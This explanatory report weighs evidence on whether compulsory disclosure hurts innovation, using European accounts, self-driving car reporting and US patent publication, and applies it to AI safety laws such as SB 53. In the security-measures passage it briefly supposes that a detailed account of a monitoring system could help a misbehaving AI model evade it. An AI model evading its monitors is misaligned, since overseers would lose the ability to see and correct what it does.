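Competitors can learn from accounts which markets are profitable and which companies are weak, and suppliers and customers can use them to bargain harder. Breuer and colleagues cite a survey of private European companies in which 61 percent worried about competitors reading their accounts and 48 percent admitted downloading a competitor's.

A fall in the number of innovators isn't always a loss, because firms that can see each other's results may avoid duplicating work. In the theoretical model that Mahieux describes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation*, two firms can innovate too much if they disclose nothing, because neither learns from the other, and too little if they must disclose everything, because each would like the other to pay for the experiment. The German data suggest that the fall there was a loss. If firms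 had merely stopped duplicating work, the returns to innovation should have held steady or risen, but profit margins and the share of sales from products new to the market both fell.

Larger firms may have gained because they had the money to enter a profitable niche once they could see it. Those that innovated could also protect their work with patents, which they came to use more. A simpler explanation is that Europe's largest companies always had to publish their accounts, so stricter thresholds exposed their smaller rivals without revealing anything new about the largest companies. Breuer and colleagues can't tell how much of the shift came from being large and how much from already having to publish.

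### More innovation after environmental and social disclosure

Another study's results were more favourable to disclosure. Gibbons, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Environmental and Social Disclosure Affect Innovation at Companies?*, describes the effects of 87 rules in 39 countries that made companies report on matters such as greenhouse gas emissions. Companies under a new rule increased research spending by 5 percent. Their patent applications rose by 60 percent, about three a year, and citations to their patents by 24 percent.

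Gibbons thinks the extra money came from investors. Some funds choose companies partly on environmental and social grounds and invest more readily when they can check a company's claims. Companies issued 11.2 percent more new shares after a rule took effect, and innovation rose most in those that depended on selling shares. The private companies in the European accounting study mostly raised money from their owners and banks, which could see the accounts anyway, so publishing the accounts helped them less.

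The 60 percent rise in patents probably does not reflect an equal rise in inventions, because research spending rose only 5 percent. Companies may have begun to patent work they would once have kept secret. Governments also chose when to adopt these rules and may have changed other policies around the same time, which could explain part of the effect. The European thresholds provide a cleaner test because they allow comparisons between industries within the same country and year.

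### What carries over to AI

Safety frameworks have more in common with emissions reports than with company accounts. Neither a framework nor a summary of risk tests shows rivals which products make money, and SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets. But the main benefit found in the environmental study may not carry over. A funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Kahn, so a lack of published safety information did little to deter investors.

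The sizes of the European effects don't apply to frontier labs either. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of firms that publish accounts can affect thousands of small manufacturers in a single industry. SB 53's main duties cover perhaps eight companies, which the press, investors and rivals already watch closely. These companies also read each other's disclosures, so each learns something in return for what it reveals. In Germany, the damage was smaller in markets with many firms, perhaps for the same reason.

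The effect might reverse in California. Europe's stricter thresholds exposed smaller firms' information to larger ones, whereas in California the large labs publish their frameworks and test summaries, which exempt firms can read. If disclosure rules hurt the companies they cover and help the others, SB 53 should slightly favour small developers, as Amodei says. If the effect depends on size instead, other large labs would be better placed to use the information.

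This reversal makes the most reassuring European result less reassuring for AI. Total innovation spending held up in Europe because large firms, which do most of the spending, gained from their smaller rivals' disclosures. In AI, the companies that spend the most are the ones that have to disclose. If disclosure seriously reduced the returns on their research, exempt start-ups couldn't make up for a cut in spending by Google or OpenAI. SB 53 avoids this problem mainly because the documents it requires reveal so little about the business, not because of its revenue threshold.

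The European accounting results are therefore a stronger reason to worry about laws that require commercially revealing information. The monthly computing reports that California's SB 27 would require resemble a management report much more than a safety framework does, because rivals could use them to see when a lab had moved resources into research. The European Union's public summary of training content raises a similar concern. The summary requirement also applies to small developers, and small companies lost the most from having to publish accounts.

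## Self-driving cars: compulsory disengagement and crash reports

Safety reporting on self-driving cars is a closer comparison to AI safety reporting than company accounts are, because governments required it while the technology was still immature. For about a decade, California required developers to report each year how often their self-driving software had to give up control, and a federal order has required crash reports since 2021. The paperwork has been a small burden. The companies' more serious complaint was that California had chosen a bad measure, which misled the public and gave companies a reason to avoid difficult tests.

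### California's yearly count

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first issued rules for testing self-driving cars in 2014. Every company with a testing permit had to file a yearly report on its "disengagements". *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defines a disengagement as switching off the self-driving mode because the technology has failed, or because safety requires the test driver to take control immediately. The company had to give the type of road, explain the cause in plain language, and state whether the driver or the software ended the self-driving mode. It also had to report how many miles each car drove itself each month.

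The DMV published the reports, and outsiders used them to calculate each company's miles per disengagement. For 2019, Google's sister company Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, averaged 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020). Zoox, a start-up, averaged about 1,700 and Apple about 118. The American public had no other standardized measure of the technology, so people used this one to judge which company was ahead.

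### Why the companies rejected the measure

In February 2019, Waymo publicized a 50 percent fall in its disengagement rate, to one every 11,017 miles (Waymo, 2019). A year later, it said the measure gave no relevant insight into its technology, according to *Waymo joins backlash against California self-driving data requirement* (Lienert and Vengattil, 2020). Cruise objected too, even though both companies had just improved their scores and led the rankings.

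One objection was that comparing companies by their scores was misleading. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, where a car meets far more hazards per mile than on a motorway. The DMV said it did not intend the reports for comparing companies, but it could not stop people from using them that way.

The companies also didn't all count the same things. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, complained that there was no clear definition of a disengagement. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020), an opinion piece from the law firm Fenwick, cites examples including "planned testing disengagements" and "perception discrepancy", a label that could cover anything from a precaution to a dangerous software fault. The companies were partly to blame. The rule required them to explain each cause, and one transportation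 lawyer told Claims Journal that some of their objections seemed disingenuous because their explanations were inadequate.

The most serious objection was that the score rewarded easy tests. Suppose a company drives 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads with one disengagement, and 1,000 miles in a crowded city centre with ten. Its score is 11,000 miles divided by 11 disengagements, or 1,000 miles per disengagement. If it drops the city tests, its score rises to 10,000, even though it has learned less about where its software fails.

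The score could also make tests less safe. Urmson worried that drivers who knew the company was counting disengagements would hesitate before taking over. An analyst quoted by the Detroit News said a low score might only mean that a company's test drivers were cautious.

It's much less clear that any of this changed how companies developed their cars. Fenwick reports that some companies accused rivals of choosing easier roads over time to appear to be progressing, but gives no figures. Apple's score rose from about one mile per disengagement to 118 in a year when it also cut its test miles sharply. The increase could reflect better software, easier routes or a different way of counting.

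Fenwick also argues that the reports discouraged simulation, because a company that drove fewer real miles looked less ready. They may have discouraged some companies, but they didn't stop Waymo or Aurora from simulating on a large scale. Waymo was simulating 20 million miles a day, so in less than two hours it covered as many miles as it drove in its Californian road tests in all of 2019 (1.45 million). Aurora was moving away from road testing and ran more than 750,000 simulated tests a day.

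If AI labs had to report how many dangerous behaviours their tests found, they would have a similar reason to choose easy tests. SB 53 mostly avoids this by requiring a summary instead, though that makes labs harder to compare.

### The federal crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, collects crash reports instead. It issued its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* in 2021 and amended it in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The order applies only to the companies it names, currently 106. They must report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

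The order covers automated driving systems, which aim to do all the driving under set conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person stays responsible. The reporting criteria are stricter for automated driving. NHTSA publishes the reports every month, after removing personal details and anything it must keep confidential. Companies may request confidentiality for only three of the published fields: the version of the system, whether it was operating in its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash.

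The number of crashes a company reports is not a good measure of its safety. A company with a large, safe fleet can report more crashes than one with a small, dangerous fleet, and companies don't have to disclose the fleet size or mileage needed to compare their crash rates. NHTSA warns that a company whose cars transmit detailed data may also report more crashes simply because it learns of more. AI labs could face the same problem with incident reports, since a lab that monitors its models closely will find more incidents to report.

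### What the crash reports cost

In 2026 NHTSA asked for permission to keep collecting the reports for another three years, which required it to estimate how much time companies spend on them. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) puts this at 19,208 hours a year across all companies, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the order. Unlike the chatbots' figures for New York's RAISE Act, this estimate comes from an agency that has handled thousands of reports.

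NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) shows the calculation. The agency expects 9,574 reports a year and assumes each takes two hours: one hour for an engineer, and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a computer systems manager and a lawyer. It then rounds the number of reports per company and adds two hours for new companies to set up accounts, which gives the published total.

The average labour cost is $126.29 an hour, so

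- yearly cost = 19,208 × $126.29 = about $2.4 million

An estimated 110 companies would spend an average of about 175 hours and $22,000 each per year on reporting. Engineers would work about 87 of those hours, or roughly two working weeks.

The Texas transport department and a trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, questioned the estimates. NHTSA replied that some crashes are complex but many reports are straightforward, and kept its figures. The documents aren't entirely consistent. The notice that will appear on the form gives 30 minutes per report, not two hours, and one passage of the supporting statement puts the reduction at 30,220.5 hours, although the two totals differ by only 12,111.

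Changing the time per report shows how much these doubts matter. The ten-hour figure below is an assumption, deliberately far above the official one.

| Hours per report | Total hours a year | Total cost | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,787 | $0.6 million | $5,500 |
| 2 | 19,208 | $2.4 million | $22,000 |
| 10 | 95,740 | $12.1 million | $110,000 |

Even at ten hours per report, the cost would be trivial for a carmaker and manageable for most companies that can afford a fleet of self-driving cars. It rises with the number of crashes, unlike the cost of writing an AI safety framework, so a small company with a few test cars usually pays very little.

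Like the estimates for AI laws, these figures cover only staff time. NHTSA says it has no basis for estimating other costs.

### What NHTSA relaxed in 2025

The drop in hours came partly from an amendment that took effect in June 2025.

| Duty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that kill someone or send someone to hospital, or in which the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within one day and update within ten | Report within five days |
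| Less serious crashes of automated driving systems | Report all of them monthly | Report monthly if damage exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something |
| Months with no crashes | File a report confirming this | Nothing |
| A crash that involves two reporting companies | Both report | One reports, unless the other has different information |
| New information | Update any important detail | Update only listed details |

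NHTSA found that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own investigators often didn't follow up for several days. Companies usually contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash anyway. The short deadline was therefore a burden with little benefit, and AI laws that set deadlines of 24 or 72 hours could have the same problem. A short deadline would be more useful for AI incidents if the government could act within hours, for example by warning other labs about an attack in progress.

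Lighter duties explain only part of the fall in burden hours. NHTSA attributes 5,639 hours to types of paperwork that it abolished. The other 6,472 reflect narrower duties, companies' growing experience and better estimates combined. The agency rejected some suggestions for collecting more data, such as total mileage and near misses, because of the extra work for companies. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

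### What replaced California's reports

California abolished disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. An earlier draft of the rule change, described in the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), would still have made companies count disengagements when they applied to test without a driver. Companies objected that many disengagements were routine and had little to do with safety, and the DMV accepted this in its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

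The DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. But its text covered only failures and cases where safety required a takeover. If the regulator and the companies both read the rule more broadly than it was written, Urmson's complaint about the definition was fair.

Companies now have to file monthly reports on:

- system failures that make a test driver take over;
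- driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and need a person to move them;
- sudden braking during tests on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more;
- the number of miles driven.

The old reports missed some of the problems that most affected the public. Companies with a permit for commercial service didn't have to file them, and the DMV learned about stranded robotaxis from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The new reports also cover commercial service, except for the braking data.

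Monthly reports could take more work than yearly ones, but the DMV tried to limit the extra work. It had planned to require a written explanation of every braking event, but dropped this because staff would have had to review each one by hand. The remaining requirements are mostly for data that a car's software can record automatically, such as the time, location and loss of speed. Crash reports will use the federal format, even if the federal order lapses.

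Other parts of the 2026 rules are more likely to slow companies down. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes that companies must now submit a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe, which the DMV will assess before granting a permit. They must also complete a minimum number of test miles. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum for light vehicles as 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. A company with 25 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need 20 days for each stage. Heavy trucks need ten times as many miles, so 25 trucks would need 200 days per stage at the same rate. Companies can write monthly reports while they keep testing, but they can't start commercial service until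 they have driven the required miles.

### Did companies take their testing elsewhere?

Claims Journal wrote in 2020 that Arizona and Florida had become centres for testing partly because they didn't require disclosure. It quoted no company that had moved for this reason. Waymo ran its commercial service in Phoenix and used California mainly for engineering development, but didn't attribute this to the compulsory reports.

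The number of companies with a California permit to test self-driving vehicles with a driver has fallen. The California State Assembly counted 36 in June 2026, down from a peak of 58, though Fenwick counted 66 in June 2020. Seven companies, including Bosch and Samsung, let their permits lapse around early 2021, according to The Robot Report. Some may have done so because they disliked the reports, but others may have run out of money or given up on self-driving cars. Two of them, Torc Robotics and TuSimple, were developing heavy trucks, which California banned from self-driving tests until 2026.

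Crash reports give a rough idea of where self-driving cars operate. Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 crashes of self-driving vehicles in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. Every other state, including Florida, had fewer than 100. Crashes depend on traffic as well as mileage, so California's share of the driving may be smaller than its share of the crashes. But these numbers make a large exodus from California seem unlikely, and they suggest that Florida never became a major centre.

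Testing in California also grew, from nearly 2.9 million autonomous miles in 2019 to more than 9 million in the year to November 2025, almost half of them without a driver. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and by September 2025 it was providing more than a million passenger trips a month.

This growth shows that the reporting rules didn't prevent a successful industry, but without them companies might have tested more or started commercial service sooner. California also had advantages that could have outweighed a moderate burden, such as its engineers, its investors and the headquarters of several leading companies. And much of the growth was in commercial service, which the disengagement rule didn't cover, although the federal crash order did.

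None of these figures comes from a causal study. One such study could compare how the same companies' testing changed in California and in similar states when California introduced or abolished its reports. Even that would be difficult, because California also required permits, which other states might not have, and it abolished the reports on the same day that it introduced safety cases and minimum mileage. The federal order applies in every state, so there is no unregulated state for comparison.

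### Kaizr, Pony.ai and Cruise

The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit, so a company can be stopped from testing because of what it reports or because it fails to report. The simplest case is Kaizr, a small company that tested on Californian roads. The DMV suspended its permit in February 2021 because it hadn't filed its disengagement report, according to The Robot Report. The reporting rule directly halted Kaizr's development, though the company could have avoided this by filing the report.

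Pony.ai's case is more useful to critics of disclosure. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Rounding errors had made the software misjudge a harmless discrepancy in the car's location and shut down. The company fixed the code immediately, and NHTSA decided that the three affected cars didn't need to leave the road permanently. But the DMV had already taken away Pony.ai's permit after learning of the crash. By late 2022 the company could test again, but only with a safety driver. The interruption to testing lasted much longer than the repair, and the California State Assembly's account mentions no attempt to hide anything.

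In August 2023, Cruise agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet after its robotaxis had blocked emergency vehicles and one had collided with a fire engine. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before the part that showed the dragging.

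Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver in California. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in late 2024, though it still uses the technology for driver assistance.

It's hard to know how much of this resulted from the failure to disclose. The crash was serious, and the DMV might have suspended Cruise even if the company had shown it the whole video right away. But a regulator that relies on companies' own accounts has good reason to stop a company it no longer trusts. Full disclosure might have led to a shorter suspension, like Pony.ai's. The halt didn't stop the wider industry, since Waymo kept expanding, but it removed one of Waymo's closest competitors.

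In all three cases, a report or the lack of one prompted the DMV to act, but the DMV could stop the companies only because it controlled their permits. SB 53 gives California no such power over AI labs, so a lab that misled the state about an incident would risk a fine but could keep training and releasing models. If AB 1 became law and the state could suspend a model, a lab that reported an incident honestly might face a delay like Pony.ai's, while one that hid the worst part might be treated more like Cruise.

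## Earlier publication of US patent applications

A patent application has to explain how the invention works, while a crash report reveals very little about a self-driving car's software. Patents are therefore a harder test of the fear that telling rivals more slows innovation. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 made most US patent applications public about a year and a half earlier. The most thorough study of the Act finds that ideas spread faster and that the most affected companies spent more on research, though other researchers have found that some companies cut back.

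### What the Act changed

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights that now last until 20 years after filing. In exchange, the inventor must describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. Before the Act, the US patent office published that description only when it granted the patent, which in 2000 took about three and a half years on average. It never published applications that it rejected or that inventors withdrew. For applications filed since 29 November 2000, it normally publishes the description 18 months after filing, whether or not it has granted the patent.

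Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose early publication, according to a summary published by CEPR, a network of economists. They argued that it would stifle the flow of new inventions and were particularly worried about small inventors who compete with multinational companies.

Congress gave inventors two protections. Those who seek a patent only in the United States can opt out of early publication and keep their application secret until the office grants the patent. Once inventors have a patent, they can claim reasonable royalties from anyone who used the invention between publication and grant, as long as the patent's claims have stayed substantially the same.

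The Act is a good natural experiment because its timing had little to do with how fast Americans were inventing. In trade negotiations in 1994, the United States had agreed to align its rules with other countries'. The Act also affected some fields much more than others. Patents on digital communications had been taking about 48 months to grant, so the Act brought their publication forward by about 30 months, but it made almost no difference to patents on artificial flowers and wigs, which had been taking 19 months.

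### American patents and their European twins

Many inventors apply for a patent on the same invention in both the United States and Europe. The European Patent Office has published applications after 18 months since it opened in 1977, so the Act changed when the American version became public but not when its European "twin" did. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, used this to measure the Act's effects. They matched 316,563 American patents, filed between 1998 and 2003, with their European twins. In simplified form, they estimated

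- effect = change in the American patents − change in their European twins

If citations to the American patents rose 12 percent after the Act, for example, and citations to their twins rose 4 percent, the estimated effect would be about 8 percent. The two patents in each pair describe the same invention, so its quality and field can't explain the difference.

Hegde and colleagues could not use the twins to study every outcome. To study abandoned applications, they compared American figures from before and after the Act. To study research spending, they compared listed companies that the Act affected to different degrees.

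| Outcome | Change after the Act | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Citations from other inventors within five years of publication | Up 5.7% | Twins |
| Citations from other inventors within ten years | Up 14.7% | Twins |
| Time from filing to the first few citations | Down 25% to 29% | Twins |
| Overlap with a typical later patent in the same field | Up 12% | Twins |
| Overlap with the most similar later patents | Down 2.1% | Twins |
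| Share of applications that inventors abandoned | Down by up to 5.2% | Before and after |
| Research spending | Up 4% for companies whose patents became public about 16 months sooner | More and less affected companies |

Inventors cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations are a rough measure of how far an idea has spread. The first citations came sooner partly because nobody can cite a patent they can't see. That doesn't explain the rise in total citations, because the count begins only when the patent becomes public. Within three years of publication, however, the American patents received fewer citations than before, relative to their twins. That may be because the count used to begin when the office granted the patent, which usually brings a burst of attention.

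Several checks suggest that earlier publication caused the rise in citations. The Act didn't affect patents that the US office granted within 18 months, and citations to those patents didn't rise. Companies' citations to their own patents showed no consistent change either, as one would expect, since a company already knows about its own work. When the comparison used Japanese twins, the time to a first citation fell by 37 percent, compared with 20 percent in the equivalent European analysis. Publication in the US seems to have mattered most when the foreign version was in a language that few Americans could read.

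The result for research spending is the most relevant to AI, but the evidence for it is weaker. It covers only listed companies, and the period from 1998 to 2003 includes the dot-com boom and crash. However, Hegde and colleagues found that spending at the most and least affected companies had followed similar trends before the Act. They calculate that raising the US tax credit for research by 6 to 16 percentage points would have increased spending by about as much. The number of US patent applications also grew relative to Europe.

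### How earlier publication can help inventors

Early publication lets other inventors build on an idea a year or two sooner, which could explain why distantly related patents began to overlap more. Early publication also warns inventors when someone else has had the same idea, so they can stop or change direction. That fits the fall in overlap between the most similar patents, although this fall didn't appear when the researchers compared the patents' wording instead of their technical categories.

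Hegde and colleagues include the warning effect in a theoretical model. Suppose an inventor spends *c* on developing a patent, and *q* is the chance that nobody else has already applied for the same thing. When other applications are secret, the inventor spends *c* before finding out. When they are public, the inventor spends it only if there is no duplicate, so

- expected cost with secret applications = *c*
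- expected cost with published applications = *q* × *c*

If developing the patent costs $200,000 and there is a one-in-ten chance of a duplicate, early publication saves the inventor $20,000 on average.

In the model, earlier publication could also reduce total innovation through free-riding, because some companies would wait to profit from ideas that others publish instead of developing their own. Hegde and colleagues conclude from the rise in patenting and research spending that the benefits of earlier publication were larger than any loss from free-riding.

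But the Act forced very few companies to reveal anything still secret. Most other countries already published applications after 18 months, so rivals could read the foreign application for any invention whose owner had filed one, including every invention in the twin study. Owners who applied only in the United States could opt out, and 8.6 percent of successful applicants did. The study is good evidence that making information easier to find helps other inventors, but weaker evidence about laws that force companies to reveal secrets. It also fits the California Report's view that disclosing what rivals can already learn does little harm.

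### Companies that cut their research

Valentine (2019, *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*) studied the same Act and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. She compared companies whose patents had typically taken more than 18 months to become public with those whose patents had become public sooner, over the five years before and after the Act. The first group reduced its research spending relative to company size by 10 to 13 percent compared with the second. The largest quarter of companies made no significant change, while smaller ones cut back and lost market share. This is similar to what Breuer and colleagues found when European companies had to publish their accounts, and it supports the laureates' worry about small inventors.

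The two studies may disagree partly because they measured exposure to the Act differently. Valentine used how long each company's patents had taken to become public, which can depend on the company's size, lawyers and patenting strategy. Hegde and colleagues used the average delay in each technical field, which a single company can hardly influence, so their comparison is somewhat more convincing. However, Valentine also compared American companies with European ones, which avoids this problem, and still found a fall.

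A later study suggests that both effects occurred, but at different companies. Kim and Valentine (2021), in *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures*, found that innovation rose at companies whose rivals now revealed more and fell at companies whose own disclosures reached their competitors. Hegde and colleagues cite this study in support of their results, while Hussinger and Issah (2024), in *Early Patent Disclosure and R&D Investment in Family Firms*, cite it mainly as evidence of harm. In Hussinger and Issah's sample of S&P 500 companies, family firms cut research spending after the Act relative to other firms, and the effect was stronger when the founding generation was still in control. S&P 500 companies are all large, so size alone doesn't determine who loses from disclosure.

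Compulsory disclosure of AI methods could therefore affect the leading lab differently from the field as a whole. A lab that is well ahead would reveal more than it learned, which could weaken its reasons to invest, while the labs behind it would catch up faster. The most capable models could arrive earlier or later, depending on how much the leader cut back and how much the others gained.

### What investors did

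Early publication can also affect a company through its shareholders. *When patent disclosure attracts the wrong crowd* (2026), an article from the Spanish business school IESE, describes a study by Wehrheim, Blanco and Garcia of 13,178 quarterly observations from 1,916 companies that did research between 1999 and 2002. The companies most affected by the Act attracted more short-term investors before their applications became public, while long-term investors didn't change their holdings.

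These investors bet on good news, buying shares early based on private information or signs such as a rise in research spending or hiring. Publication then made the shares easier to trade, which gave the investors a chance to sell at a profit. The effect was strongest at companies whose disclosures were easy to anticipate and at companies that outsiders found hard to assess. IESE considers this harmful because innovative companies need patient shareholders, and short-term ones may press managers for quick results. The article doesn't give the size of the effect.

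In an earlier paper, *Mandated disclosure, institutional investors and stock price informativeness* (2021), the same researchers, Blanco, García and Wehrheim, compared industries with long patent delays, such as biotechnology (44.6 months on average), with industries where delays were shorter. They looked at the four quarters before and after the Act took effect. The first early publications weren't due until May 2002, so the researchers could measure how investors responded to the prospect of disclosure.

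In that paper, large investors such as funds bought more shares in the affected companies, which the researchers saw as a good sign. They argued that managers who expect to disclose their work waste less money, so shareholders don't have to watch them as closely. The 2026 study separates short-term from long-term investors, which may explain its more negative conclusion.

IESE's findings don't contradict those of Hegde and colleagues, because a company could have more impatient shareholders and still increase its research. But if those shareholders had forced large cuts, research spending should have fallen at the most affected companies, and Hegde and colleagues found that it rose. Valentine's results would fit IESE's concern better, but she attributes the cuts to competition. Published applications gave investors something besides the latest earnings to judge a company by, and *The Mitigating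 Effect of Pending Patent Disclosure on Myopic R&D Underinvestment* found that the Act made companies less likely to cut research for short-term profits, especially those under pressure to meet earnings targets.

SB 53 is unlikely to cause the kind of trading that IESE describes, because developers choose when to release a model and its transparency report. Investors might well try to guess when a major model will arrive, but they would do that even without the law. Reports on a fixed timetable, such as the monthly computing figures in California's SB 27, would give investors known dates to plan around.

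### What AI disclosures reveal to rivals

A patent describes how to make an invention, though not always well. Hussinger and Issah cite a survey in which only 38 percent of scientists with the relevant skills thought they could recreate an invention from its patent. By contrast, a safety framework or transparency report usually contains little about how the lab built its model.

But a patent also lets its owner stop others from using the invention, and an AI disclosure doesn't. If a system card describes a useful training method that the lab hasn't patented, a rival can start using it the same day. Patent applications also stay secret for 18 months, which would cover several generations of AI models. Results from patents therefore give too optimistic a picture of laws that make AI labs publish their methods. The lack of legal protection matters less for ordinary safety disclosures, because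 they contain little that a rival could copy.

How much a rival could learn varies a lot between types of disclosure. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Disclosure | What a rival could learn | Value to a rival | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Which dangers the lab takes seriously, and what it has promised to do about them | Very low | The public |
| Test results for a released model | What the model can do | Low | The public, in summary |
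| Training data | Which sources the lab used | Medium to high | The public, under the EU's rules and California's AB 2013 |
| Security measures | How the lab protects its models | Low for rivals, high for attackers | The public, in general terms |
| Internal use | How the lab uses AI in its research, and what it may release next | High | Regulators |

Risk thresholds contain almost nothing that would help a rival build a better model, but they could influence how careful the rival is. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer might point to a competitor's weaker practices to argue that its own are good enough.

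Test results reveal more when a model is still secret, because rivals learn from them what is possible. Labs still sometimes publish them voluntarily. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic announced detailed benchmark results for it, including a large jump in hacking ability.

Training data is a more serious concern. A list of sources can help a rival decide what to collect or license. But it doesn't show how the lab filtered the data or how much of each source it used, which may matter as much.

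With security measures, the level of detail matters most. Charnock and colleagues distinguish methods for shaping a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch violations. Labs can usually describe the methods without exposing a specific weakness, but a precise account of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, evade it. That is mainly a safety problem, though a break-in could also expose a lab's secrets.

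Internal use is the most commercially sensitive of the five. Describing where a lab uses models in its training process could reveal the lab's plans and a new way to speed up research. Labs have again volunteered some of this information. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its Codex coding system to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models, and Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average.

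### Redactions and confidential reports

Rivals don't see much of the most sensitive information, with training data the main exception, because California allows redactions and confidential summaries and the EU keeps documentation confidential. The European Code of Practice requires signatories to describe how they have used a model to develop other models, but that description goes to the AI Office.

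Charnock and colleagues suggest ways for labs to publish more without revealing much sensitive information. A lab could tell regulators immediately which family a new model belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay. It could also share details with an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. They expect setting up the process to take most of the work and later reports to take comparatively little, though they didn't estimate the hours.

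Secrecy also removes some of the benefits of disclosure. *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation* (Kim, 2019) analysed the text of patents and found that, after the 1999 Act, companies with the most to lose wrote theirs so as to hide useful business information. *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation* (Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) compared patents that had gone to strict and lenient examiners more or less at random. The lenient examiners allowed poorer descriptions, and those patents led to significantly less follow-on innovation.

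A heavily redacted framework would similarly do little harm to the lab that published it, and other labs would learn little from it about managing risks. Readers can't check whether a developer's reasons for its redactions are good, but from 2028 Illinois's auditors will be able to compare the redacted and full versions every year.
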